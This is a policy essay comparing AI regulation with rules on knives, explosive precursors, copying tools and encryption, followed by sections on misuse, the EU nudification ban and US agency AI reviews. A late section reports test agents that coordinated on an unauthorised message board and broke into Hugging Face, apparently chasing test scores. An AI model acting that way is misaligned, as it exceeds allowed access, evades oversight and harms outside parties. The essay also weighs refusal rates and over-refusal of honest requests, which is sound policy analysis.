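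When the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, consulted the public on the ban on zombie-style knives, 63 per cent of the 2,443 respondents to that question opposed it. Many thought the government should pursue people who use knives as weapons and leave everyone else alone. Perault makes the same argument about AI. The respondents chose to take part and included collectors and outdoor enthusiasts, so the figure is a poor guide to public opinion.

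The Home Office's *Government response to consultation and summary of public responses* (2023) says ministers went ahead with the ban because they thought these blades were designed to look menacing and that anyone using one for honest work could find a substitute. The details of the ban follow from that reasoning. Makers often put one hole in a machete so the owner can hang it up, but industry experts told the Home Office that more holes make it a worse tool. A bread knife stays legal because its only edge is serrated.

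Even a careful definition covers some tools made for innocent uses. In *Prohibiting ninja swords* (2024), the Home Office admitted that its proposed wording would ban a 21-inch Japanese knife for cutting up tuna but leave a 27.5-inch one legal.

Killers use kitchen knives more often than any design on the banned list. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), they used one in 95 of the 205 homicides with a sharp instrument in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. A year earlier, machetes accounted for 7 per cent of such killings and combat or military-style knives for 5 per cent, according to the BBC's *Majority of teen homicide victims killed by blade, says ONS*. Lawmakers would ban kitchen knives first if they went by deaths alone, but they have left them on sale because almost every household needs one.

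It is too early to know whether the ban on zombie-style knives saved lives. It was in force for about half of the year to March 2025, when killings with kitchen knives fell by 11 per cent, from 107 to 95, and killings with all other sharp instruments fell by 29 per cent, from 154 to 110. A successful ban would produce a larger fall in the second group, but that group includes weapons that the police could not identify and many that are still legal. The ONS also warns that homicide figures fluctuate from year to year.

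Some people would change the design of kitchen knives too. In *The Case for Banning Pointed Knives*, Farrell and Davies (2025) note that Louis XIV of France banned pointed knives in 1669, and that round-tipped table knives are now so common that hardly anyone thinks of them as crime prevention. The Independent reported that Yvette Cooper, as Home Secretary, said the government was considering a ban on pointed kitchen knives, but that she left it out of the measures she then announced. The government has since turned to regulating sellers. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes stricter age checks for knives sold online, and *Licensing for knife sales* (2025), a Home Office consultation, proposed licensing sellers and importers.

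British law therefore supports only part of the comparison. Nobody holds a knife maker responsible for a stabbing with an ordinary kitchen knife, which is consistent with Howard's remarks about toolmakers. But the law regulates knives as well as stabbings, and it bans designs that have few innocent uses.

### Chemicals that can become explosives

Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair, but at higher concentrations people can also use it to make bombs. In Britain, the Poisons Act 1972 requires members of the public to have a licence to buy, own or use it above a concentration of 12 per cent, whatever their purpose. Similar limits apply to other "explosives precursors", chemicals that people can use to make explosives.

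According to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, a licence costs £39.50 and lasts up to three years. Officials check the applicant's criminal record and health. They automatically refuse anyone who could do the job with something safer, which rules out most requests for chemicals to unblock a drain. Similarly, an ethical reviewer of an AI application considers whether the task needs a machine at all.

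Businesses don't need a licence to buy these precursors for their work, but the seller has to check the buyer's identity and judge whether the chemical fits the buyer's trade. The seller must also report a suspicious purchase within 24 hours. *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons*, the Home Office's guide for sellers, gives examples of suspicious behaviour, such as insisting on cash or refusing to explain what the product is for.

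The precursor rules depend on a threshold, as California's and the EU's rules on AI models do. But the precursor threshold is based on the strength of a solution, which a chemist can measure and which is a much better guide to danger than training compute, the measure used for models.

### Video recorders and programs that break copy protection

The classic US legal defence of a tool with good and bad uses comes from *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy their programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, holding that selling copying equipment does not by itself make a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

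The court borrowed this rule from patent law. It reasoned that giving Universal and Disney control over the recorder would affect the viewers and producers of all other programmes, many of whom had no objection to home recording. The two companies together owned well under 10 per cent of television programming. The main lawful use of the recorder was to save a programme to watch later.

The justices also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. They contrasted this with cases in which the defendant could control what the infringer did. A developer that runs a model on its own servers processes every request, so it has far more contact with its users than Sony had.

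That distinction now matters less in copyright law. In March 2026, the Supreme Court held that the internet provider Cox was not liable for subscribers who shared music illegally, even though it had a continuing relationship with them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company can be liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Under that test, the provider of a general-purpose model would normally avoid liability, but the seller of a program marketed for copying protected films would not.

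These rulings settle when one private party can make another pay for copyright infringement. They do not prevent Congress from regulating a tool, as it did in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act bans selling products for getting around the digital locks on films, music and software. A product is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for that purpose, if it has only limited commercial value for anything else, or if the seller markets it for breaking locks. The ban also covers individual components of a larger product.

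The Act can therefore forbid a tool that the Betamax rule would protect. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a federal court in California ruled against a company that sold software for copying DVDs, even though customers could use it to back up discs they owned. The government can grant exemptions to the Act. For example, an exemption can let teachers unlock a film to show a short extract, but it does not make it legal to sell them a program that unlocks the film.

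Legislators had reason to target the tool, because a film studio cannot watch what millions of people do with DVDs at home, and suing them one at a time would cost more than it recovered. The studio can easily find a company that advertises copying software. But free programs are harder to stop, and people kept sharing code for unlocking DVDs long after the courts ruled against it.

### Encryption

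US export controls on encryption failed to stop it from spreading. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers as well as the messages of criminals and foreign spies. Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition under its export rules.

Companies could more easily export weaker encryption products, commonly with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours with some 250 computers. Foreign companies could sell stronger products. The controls left many honest customers with poor protection and did little to stop a determined adversary from getting better encryption.

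Businesses also needed strong encryption to take payments online. In January 2000, the government removed most of the restrictions, though it kept some reporting duties and continued to bar exports to certain countries. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys from the old policy.

Governments turned to regulating the people who use encryption. In Britain, police can order a suspect to hand over an encryption key or a readable copy of a file. A suspect who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or up to five in cases involving national security or child abuse.

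| Tool | Rule on the tool | Rule on the use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife (Britain) | No sale to children | Offences of wounding, threatening, and carrying without good reason | Almost everyone needs one |
| Zombie-style knife, ninja sword (England and Wales) | Ban on making, selling and owning | The same offences | Few innocent uses, and substitutes exist |
| Explosives precursors (Britain) | Licence for private buyers, checks on business buyers | Offences of making explosives or causing an explosion | One buyer could kill many people |
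| Video recorder (US) | No liability just for selling it | Copyright infringement | Substantial lawful uses |
| Program for breaking copy protection (US) | Ban on making and selling | Copyright infringement, and a ban on unlocking protected works | Individual copiers are hard to catch |
| Encryption (US, Britain) | US export controls, mostly lifted by 2000 | Ordinary crimes, and in Britain refusing to hand over a key | Foreign supply, and honest users' need for protection |

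### What predicts a rule on the tool

Six well-known examples cannot establish a general rule about how lawmakers act, but they suggest five factors that make lawmakers more likely to regulate a tool itself. Applying these factors leads to different conclusions for a general-purpose model and for an application with a single harmful purpose, such as the EU-banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

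A rule on the tool is easier to justify when one person can do enormous damage with it. Someone with a knife can usually attack only one person at a time, whereas the four men who bombed London's transport system on 7 July 2005 killed 52 people with explosives made with concentrated hydrogen peroxide. A small model that drafts letters is close to the knife in this respect, while one that can break into company networks unaided is closer to the hydrogen peroxide. A sexual-image app is in between, because one user can humiliate a whole school with it but not cause mass deaths.

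The high share of lawful uses is an argument against banning the general-purpose model. Suppose people send a model 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is criminal. The model receives 10,000 criminal requests a day, yet 99.99 per cent of its use is lawful. Banning it would be like banning kitchen knives. But Britain restricts who can buy the precursors even though they too have many lawful uses, so a high share of lawful use is a much better argument against a ban than against a lighter duty. The sexual-image app resembles the zombie-style knife because it has almost no innocent use.

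Between these extremes, the answer can depend on whether the law is applied to a whole product or to a single feature. Rytr, the writing assistant that the Federal Trade Commission pursued, had many uses, but its review generator may have had only one. Under the Betamax rule, courts would tend to judge the product as a whole, whereas a law modelled on the copy-protection ban could prohibit the review generator alone.

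Legislators have less need to regulate a tool when the police can find the person who misuses it. According to the ONS, only 17 per cent of the homicides recorded in the year to March 2024 had still not led to a charge by December 2025. A hacker abroad who uses a general-purpose model, or an anonymous person who posts a fake sexual image, is much harder to reach. The company selling the image app is easier to find than either of them because it has to advertise to get customers.

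A rule is easier to enforce when few people can make the tool. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so a government that can reach them is better placed than it was with encryption, which programmers in many countries could write. Many more people can build a sexual-image app, because they can adapt an open-weight image model. A ban can close the popular apps and still leave private copies in use.

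Finally, someone has to be able to withhold the tool. A shop can refuse to sell a chemical, and a buyer who gets some eventually uses it up, but a program can be copied indefinitely. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a customer, as the shop can, or cut one off later. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can keep copying it, as they can with encryption software. The same is true of a sexual-image app that runs on the user's own computer, though a government can block one that runs on a website.

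These considerations support banning the single-purpose app, but not general-purpose models. They also make a case for duties on the few developers whose models could cause mass harm. The precursor rules are the closest precedent, since they restrict a dangerous product that many people need without taking it off the market. For an ordinary model with modest abilities, the kitchen knife is a fair comparison.

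### Scalpels and Swiss army knives

In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, also start from knives but reach a different conclusion from Perault and Howard. They point out that knives have different shapes for different purposes and are subject to different rules. Surgeons need a professional licence, and hospitals count instruments after an operation to avoid leaving one inside the patient. Airlines keep almost all knives out of the cabin, and youth camps set age limits for craft knives.

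A program trained only to recognise tumours in medical scans is like a scalpel. Because its purpose is known, a regulator can say how accurate it must be or who may use it. Coglianese and Crum compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, but think it is far more versatile than any physical tool. No regulator could list all the model's uses or write a design rule for each.

Coglianese and Crum favour regulating AI developers through *management-based regulation*, which requires a company to look for the risks of its own product, plan how to control them, carry out the plan and revise it as problems emerge. Government or independent auditors then check the work. Scrutiny would increase with the model's abilities, much as knife rules are stricter for longer blades. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) contrasts this flexible approach with fixed barriers, which they consider unrealistic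 for AI.

They would also use other kinds of rule. If a restaurant builds an ordering system on a general-purpose model, a regulator can set a standard for order accuracy. But if the restaurant then lets the system answer questions about allergies, that standard wouldn't cover its answers, and a mistake could kill a customer. Paying damages afterwards would not be enough either, and the customer's family might struggle to prove whether the developer or the restaurant was at fault.

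Their proposal relies heavily on companies to find their own problems. They accept that this works only if companies have the right incentives and regulators have enough money and expertise to notice when standards slip. Even so, their work shows that someone can take the knife comparison seriously and still support duties on developers, since the comparison includes the different rules for different kinds of knives as well as the freedom to buy a kitchen knife.

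### Are tools neutral?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the moral claim in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). He argues that people have values and act on them, while objects have no aims. He asks where in a bridge a value could be found, since the plans show heights and materials but no values. The designers' values influenced their choices, but many people with different aims usually contribute to a design, so there is little reason to attribute any one person's values to the result.

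Pitt was replying to a tradition that includes the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner retold a story about Robert Moses, who shaped much of New York's road system. Moses supposedly tried to keep poor and Black people away from the beaches on Long Island by having bridges there built too low for buses. Historians have since challenged the story, partly because the law already kept buses off those roads.

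Winner's stronger example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which was so expensive that it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as production rose. The machine's design favoured large-scale farming, and other ways of farming largely disappeared, although nobody had to plot against small farmers and no farmer misused a harvester.

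Pitt can accept all of this and still deny that the harvester contains a value. The two philosophers disagree more about how to describe the machine than about what happened to the farmers. A legislator needs only the weaker claim that a design can make some outcomes more likely, whatever its users intend. For example, a round-tipped knife cuts vegetables about as well as a pointed one but is much worse for stabbing, so a legislator could require round tips without believing that a pointed tip is bad in itself.

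Pitt's view matters more for deciding whom to blame. He holds that values lie in people, including those who design tools, so a tool's maker may be at fault even if the tool is neutral. Selling a zombie-style knife covered in violent slogans is a company's choice, and so is training an image model on sexual photographs.

The ranking tool that misjudges applicants with a gap in their work history is more like Winner's harvester than a knife. Stabbing someone is a misuse of a kitchen knife, and people can forbid it without affecting cooking. The ranking tool does harm when an employer uses it exactly as the seller intended. Since there is no separate misuse to punish, preventing the harm means changing the tool or stopping employers from using it for that task.

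### A knife neither acts nor refuses

A knife maker can't control how a knife is used after selling it. An AI model can refuse a request, such as writing a fraudster's email, and its developer decides through training and other safeguards which requests it should refuse. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can keep changing those decisions after the sale. In this respect the developer is more like a shopkeeper who sells chemical precursors and must turn away suspicious customers.

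Because an AI model can refuse requests, it is fairer to expect its developer to do something about misuse, but the developer still has to work out which users are honest. A shopkeeper can ask for a licence and see the buyer, while the developer may have only a few lines of text, in which Ng's spammer looks just like a satisfied customer. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has about as little control over its use as a knife maker has over a knife that has been sold.

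The comparison fails more seriously when a model acts. Unlike a knife, an AI agent may take many steps on its own after a single instruction, some of them illegal, as happened with some of Anthropic's agents. Coglianese and Crum imagine a Swiss army knife that can reshape its own blade for each task, and suggest that such a system behaves more like an animal or a person than a mechanical tool.

The law on animals shows in part how that suggestion could work. In England, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species must pay for the damage it does, even if the keeper was careful. Private owners also need a licence to keep many of these animals. Under a similar rule for AI agents, an agent's keeper could be harder to identify than an animal's. If an employer uses an agent that runs on the developer's servers, a court would have to decide which of them is its keeper.

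## Whether harm can be seen and stopped at the point of use

A rule against a harm works best when it applies to someone who can recognise the harm in time and prevent it. A legal duty can motivate people to act and make them look for problems they would rather ignore, but it can't give them information or control that nobody in their position has.

The recruiter's language model has a developer, several users, sometimes a separate deployer, and regulators who oversee some of its uses. The table compares what each can see of three harms and what each can do about them.

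| | Unfair ranking of job applicants | Fraudulent bank email | Bad advice about chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Doesn't see the results, but could cut off the employer | Sees the request but not its purpose, and could refuse it | Sees the conversation and can change how the model answers |
| Deployer | Can compare results across groups and switch the tool off | The developer itself, if the fraudster uses its chatbot | The developer itself, if the patient uses its chatbot |
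| User | The recruiter sees a list but not its errors, and can overrule it | The fraudster knows the purpose and could stop, but doesn't want to | The patient may not know that the advice is wrong |
| Regulator | Can demand the results and order changes | Learns of the fraud from victims | Learns of the mistake from complaints or incident reports |

A rule about the ranking should fall on the employer, which has the results for every applicant and can stop using the tool. A rule to protect the patient should fall on the developer. A mention of chest pain is enough to recognize the danger, so the developer can train the model to recommend urgent care without knowing who is asking. Harm from the email is harder to stop because only the person committing the fraud knows the email is fraudulent.

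### An email that looks innocent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use phishing emails to argue that a developer can't make a model safe by working on the model alone. In small tests for *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive messages tailored to a particular person. But the messages were ordinary emails that an honest colleague could also send. One might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to.

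A developer could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but it would also refuse many honest ones. Suppose people ask for a million emails of this kind and 1,000 of the requests are fraudulent. A model that refuses 90 per cent of the fraudulent requests and 5 per cent of the honest ones would block 900 fraudulent requests and 49,950 honest ones. About 98 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes, and the fraudsters could still reword their requests or write the emails themselves.

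Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, where more of the misuse is visible. An email provider may notice that the same message has gone to 40,000 strangers from an address created that morning. A browser can warn about the page behind the link, and a bank can delay an unusual transfer. None of these defences depends on knowing whether a person or a model wrote the text, so they also work against a fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position on catastrophic risks in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience and that drastic measures to control AI could make matters worse.

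Even if a model can't tell why someone makes a request, a developer that runs it on its own servers has records of its customers' accounts. If one customer asks for 5,000 versions of the same bank notice, the developer has good reason to suspect fraud even though each version looks innocent. A rule could require developers to watch for such patterns without expecting the model to guess anyone's purpose. Honest customers would lose some privacy, since the developer would have to examine their requests too.

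Context hardly matters for some requests. Working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and a developer can recognise them from the text. O'Keefe, who proposed that Congress approve sensitive government systems, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agrees with many of their points but thinks some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

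### When a technical rule is justified

Wang and colleagues reach a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's through liability law. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses. A rule that covers all those uses has to leave out the details that make each one dangerous. Legislators then write rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", based on technical features such as a model's size.

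One of the paper's three recommendations is a general preference for rules on uses and consequences. Its example of a technical target going wrong is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, a particular laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits and fell outside the rule, but may be as risky or riskier. AI developers could respond to a compute threshold in the same way.

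The next recommendation allows legislators to use technical triggers as a last resort, if rules on conduct are demonstrably impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule would do more good than harm. Wang and colleagues think the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons may call for such rules. They also stress that developers shouldn't escape responsibility, because a few of them supply the models that everyone else builds on, and developers can still control their systems after release. They have much less control over open-weight models.

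Finally, they want regulators to examine the whole *risk chain*, the steps that lead from intention to harm. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs an idea, genetic data, biological materials, a laboratory, and time to grow and test the result. AI may shorten the early steps, which mostly require knowledge, but the later ones still require materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. Regulators should work out which obstacles existing law relies on and whether AI has weakened them.

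Clumsy language used to give away many fraudulent emails, but a model can write them fluently. The fraudster still has to get the money out of a bank, so a rule on suspicious transfers may now be more useful.

### Sexual images made without consent

Wang and colleagues name sexual images of real people, made without their consent, as another candidate for a technical rule. Anyone can produce them cheaply and in large numbers, and they are hard to detect and remove. The maker of a "nudification" app, which undresses people in photographs, can also easily foresee how customers will use it.

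Legislators first targeted the people who share the pictures and the platforms that host them. In 2024, the EU classed sharing intimate or manipulated material without consent as a criminal form of cyber violence, according to Newswav's *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualized deepfakes*. American and British rules now give platforms 48 hours to remove such images, and the DEFIANCE Act would let American victims sue.

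These measures leave much of the work to the victim. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Those 46 are about one in six of the Parliament's women, but the degree of exposure varied widely. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Others had their name or portrait shown beside a link to an app, or appeared only in an old search result.

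Shultz and colleagues blame EU rules that apply after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images themselves. The rules also place the strictest duties on the largest platforms, but most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU.

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, gained the ability to edit pictures, and users made and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification, but key challenges remain* reports that investigations under EU platform and data-protection law began almost at once. The deepfakes also gave legislators a reason to act. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act had not included a ban, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026.

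### What the EU banned

The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. This ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, pictures of invented people, or edits that make an existing picture no more explicit. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

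A provider may not supply a system intended to make such material. Nor may it supply a system for any other purpose if three things are true:

- the system's design or abilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result
- users can get that result without significant technical modification
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

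General-purpose systems such as Grok can come under the ban in this way. The regulation lets developers build systems that can generate or alter images, but requires them to control the results, for example by cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. They must also account for foreseeable jailbreaks.

Developers of open-weight models face less legal risk. If someone retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, that would probably count as a significant technical modification, and whoever then offers the altered version would be breaking the law, rather than the original developer. After a release, the developer only has to make corrections that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. In April, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had asked legislators not to hold careful providers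 liable for other people's misuse or for jailbreaks. Legislators granted most of this request, though a provider that ignores a well-known jailbreak could still be liable.

The ban on use is narrower because it applies only to a deployer who uses a system in order to make the forbidden material, so producing some by accident is not a violation. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal reasons. If a schoolboy uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude to amuse his friends, the Act applies to the app's supplier but not the boy, whose conduct is left to national criminal law.

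The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* accurately describes the Act as prohibiting practices rather than technologies, but here supplying the tool is one of the prohibited practices. The ban therefore regulates both the tool and its use.

### The first day of the ban

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. In October, the sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide, of which 6.3 million, or about a sixth, came from the EU. They could therefore block all EU visitors and keep most of their traffic.

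The sites' main precaution was to ask users uploading photographs to tick a box confirming that they had consent. But the regulation calls for reliable proof of consent from the person in the photograph.

To avoid harming anyone, the reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. Because the person wasn't real, these results don't establish that any site broke the law, or what it would have done with a photograph of a real woman. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need to see how the sites process pictures, or have a legally protected way to test them with donated real photographs. So even when a tool is built for a single harm, someone has to be able to check its safeguards.

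Regulators also have to reach the operators. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that national authorities will share enforcement with the EU's AI Office. The Green Party complained in a press release, APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), that Austria had not yet named an authority. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that Ireland's AI Office was only five months old. It also reports that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed.

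Other companies may have more power over these sites than the model's developer has. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the sites run their own copies, Alibaba cannot see the photographs or switch the model off. But Google and Apple can remove apps from their stores, and Google can stop listing websites in its search results. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to prevent the spread of these apps. Shultz and colleagues would place legal duties on payment companies and web hosts too. These duties would apply to businesses the abuse depends on, rather than to the model or its user.

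A few days is too short a time to judge the ban. Even if it works well in Europe, it may move some of the business elsewhere. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, criticises legislators for rushing the ban and notes that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits.

### A break-in that no user asked for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board they were not supposed to have. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging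 Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how to get the highest score in the test.

No customer had misused the agents, and no employer or hospital had deployed them. OpenAI was running the test, so it had the power to stop them, but it is less clear what the company knew. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigators looked almost entirely at data from 7 to 13 July, so their work doesn't settle who could have noticed the earlier activity, or when, though only people inside OpenAI were in a position to do so.

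The incident also produced good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, because OpenAI's safeguards against misuse evidently failed to distinguish people investigating a break-in from people planning one. Defense One (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked engineers at Hugging Face who tried to use OpenAI's tools to understand the attack. The engineers turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

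OpenAI said afterwards that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT. This again suggests that behaviour depends on the setting. It also means that reviewing the finished product is a poor way to find the problem. Suppose an agent tries to break in once in 100 runs during development and once in 10,000 in the product. A reviewer who ran the product 500 times would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no attempt, while 500 runs in the developer's test would almost certainly reveal at least one.

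### Would a rule on uses have applied?

Most rules on uses apply only once someone supplies a system or puts it to use. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that under the EU's AI Act a provider places a system on the market when it first makes the system available there in the course of business. Agents in an internal test have not yet been placed on the market, and the Act largely exempts testing and development before release. A fundamental-rights assessment by a future deployer would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

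Hacking is a crime, but apparently no person intended this break-in, so civil law is more promising than criminal law. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

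The word "foreseeable" matters because Wang and colleagues doubt that the developer of a general-purpose model can foresee what its customers will do. But in July OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability, so it didn't have to predict any customer's behaviour. It is much easier to foresee that agents in such a test might attack something outside it than to foresee a stranger's fraud. California could therefore win without making developers responsible for every misuse of their models. A win would also show, as Chisholm would expect, that existing law can apply to what a developer does before release, though only after the damage is done.

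Supporters of use-based rules could reply that the test was itself a use of AI. If an organisation runs agents that can break into networks, a legislature could require it to isolate and monitor them and keep a means of shutting them down, much as laboratory safety rules apply before anyone sells a product. Such a rule would regulate an activity, but in practice it would apply mainly to the few companies that build these agents, and inspectors would have to examine their internal work. It would then differ little from the company rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

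A duty to test models would not have been enough, because the harm happened during a test. The SAFE AI draft would have evaluators examine a model before its internal use, but to prevent such harm they would also need power over how the company runs its own tests.

### What evidence would change the answer

For harms like the unfair ranking, the deployer is the right one to regulate as long as it alone holds the results. That could change if one supplier ran the same tool for thousands of employers, because the supplier could compare their results and find a pattern too faint for any single employer to notice. Evidence that suppliers detect such faults earlier than employers do would justify moving more of the duty to suppliers.

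For fraud, the case for a legal duty to refuse depends heavily on how many honest requests a developer must refuse to stop one dishonest request. In the example above, it is about 55. If better account monitoring reduced that number to one or two, the duty would be much easier to defend. Proof that banks and email providers could no longer keep up with AI-written fraud would also strengthen the case for acting earlier, even if that meant refusing more honest requests.

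The nudification ban will test whether rules on tools reduce harm, provided that researchers count victims and not only site visits. Fewer visits to the ten best-known sites could mean that abuse had fallen or that users had moved to private copies of open-weight models. Surveys of schools and victims would help to distinguish the two. If the apps closed but the number of new victims stayed the same, legislators would have reason to put more effort into finding offenders.

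The July attack is a single incident at a single company, so it doesn't show how common it is for agents to act without anyone's instruction. If agents often did this when customers were using them, deployers would also need duties to supervise their agents. If it happened mostly during development, inspections of AI companies would matter more, because rules that apply only once a customer uses an agent would take effect too late.

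## Whether review before deployment prevents harm

A review prevents harm only if someone carries it out, it leads to a change in the system or a decision not to use it, and fewer people are harmed as a result. An agency can complete an assessment and then launch the system unchanged. A reviewer can also insist on a change that makes no difference to the people the system affects. The evidence is strongest on whether reviews take place, because anyone can count published documents, and weakest on whether they reduce harm.

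### A duty on American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current US rule for the federal government's own use of AI in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Decisions about jobs, credit, housing and government services can qualify.

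Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

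Agencies had 365 days to document all this for the systems they already used. They had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. But the memorandum also gives them three lawful ways to avoid the requirements:

- An official can decide in writing that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses does not really meet the definition.
- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.
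- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if complying would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

### What happened at the deadline

The year ended on 3 April 2026. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results.

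| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, whose independent review was incomplete |
| State | Retired one pilot, and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
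| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the rule had an effect. Its systems include AI that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast exams, so the assessments concern serious risks. But a completed entry shows only that someone filled it in. The department may have withdrawn the four systems because a review found a fault or because nobody had finished the paperwork. FedScoop does not report which.

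Reclassifying a system can be correct. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, at a national laboratory. An assistant that summarises documents is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency makes this judgement about its own system, and a lower classification immediately reduces its work.

The same incentive existed under the previous administration's similar rules. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) at first classed 33 per cent of its AI uses in 2024 as affecting safety or rights, then reduced the share to 20 per cent after downgrading several immigration tools.

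### Reviews that came after deployment

Review matters more at DHS than at most agencies because its systems can affect whom the government stops, detains or deports. In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but exempt on closer examination, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department said most of those 46 were exempt because the AI only supported a decision.

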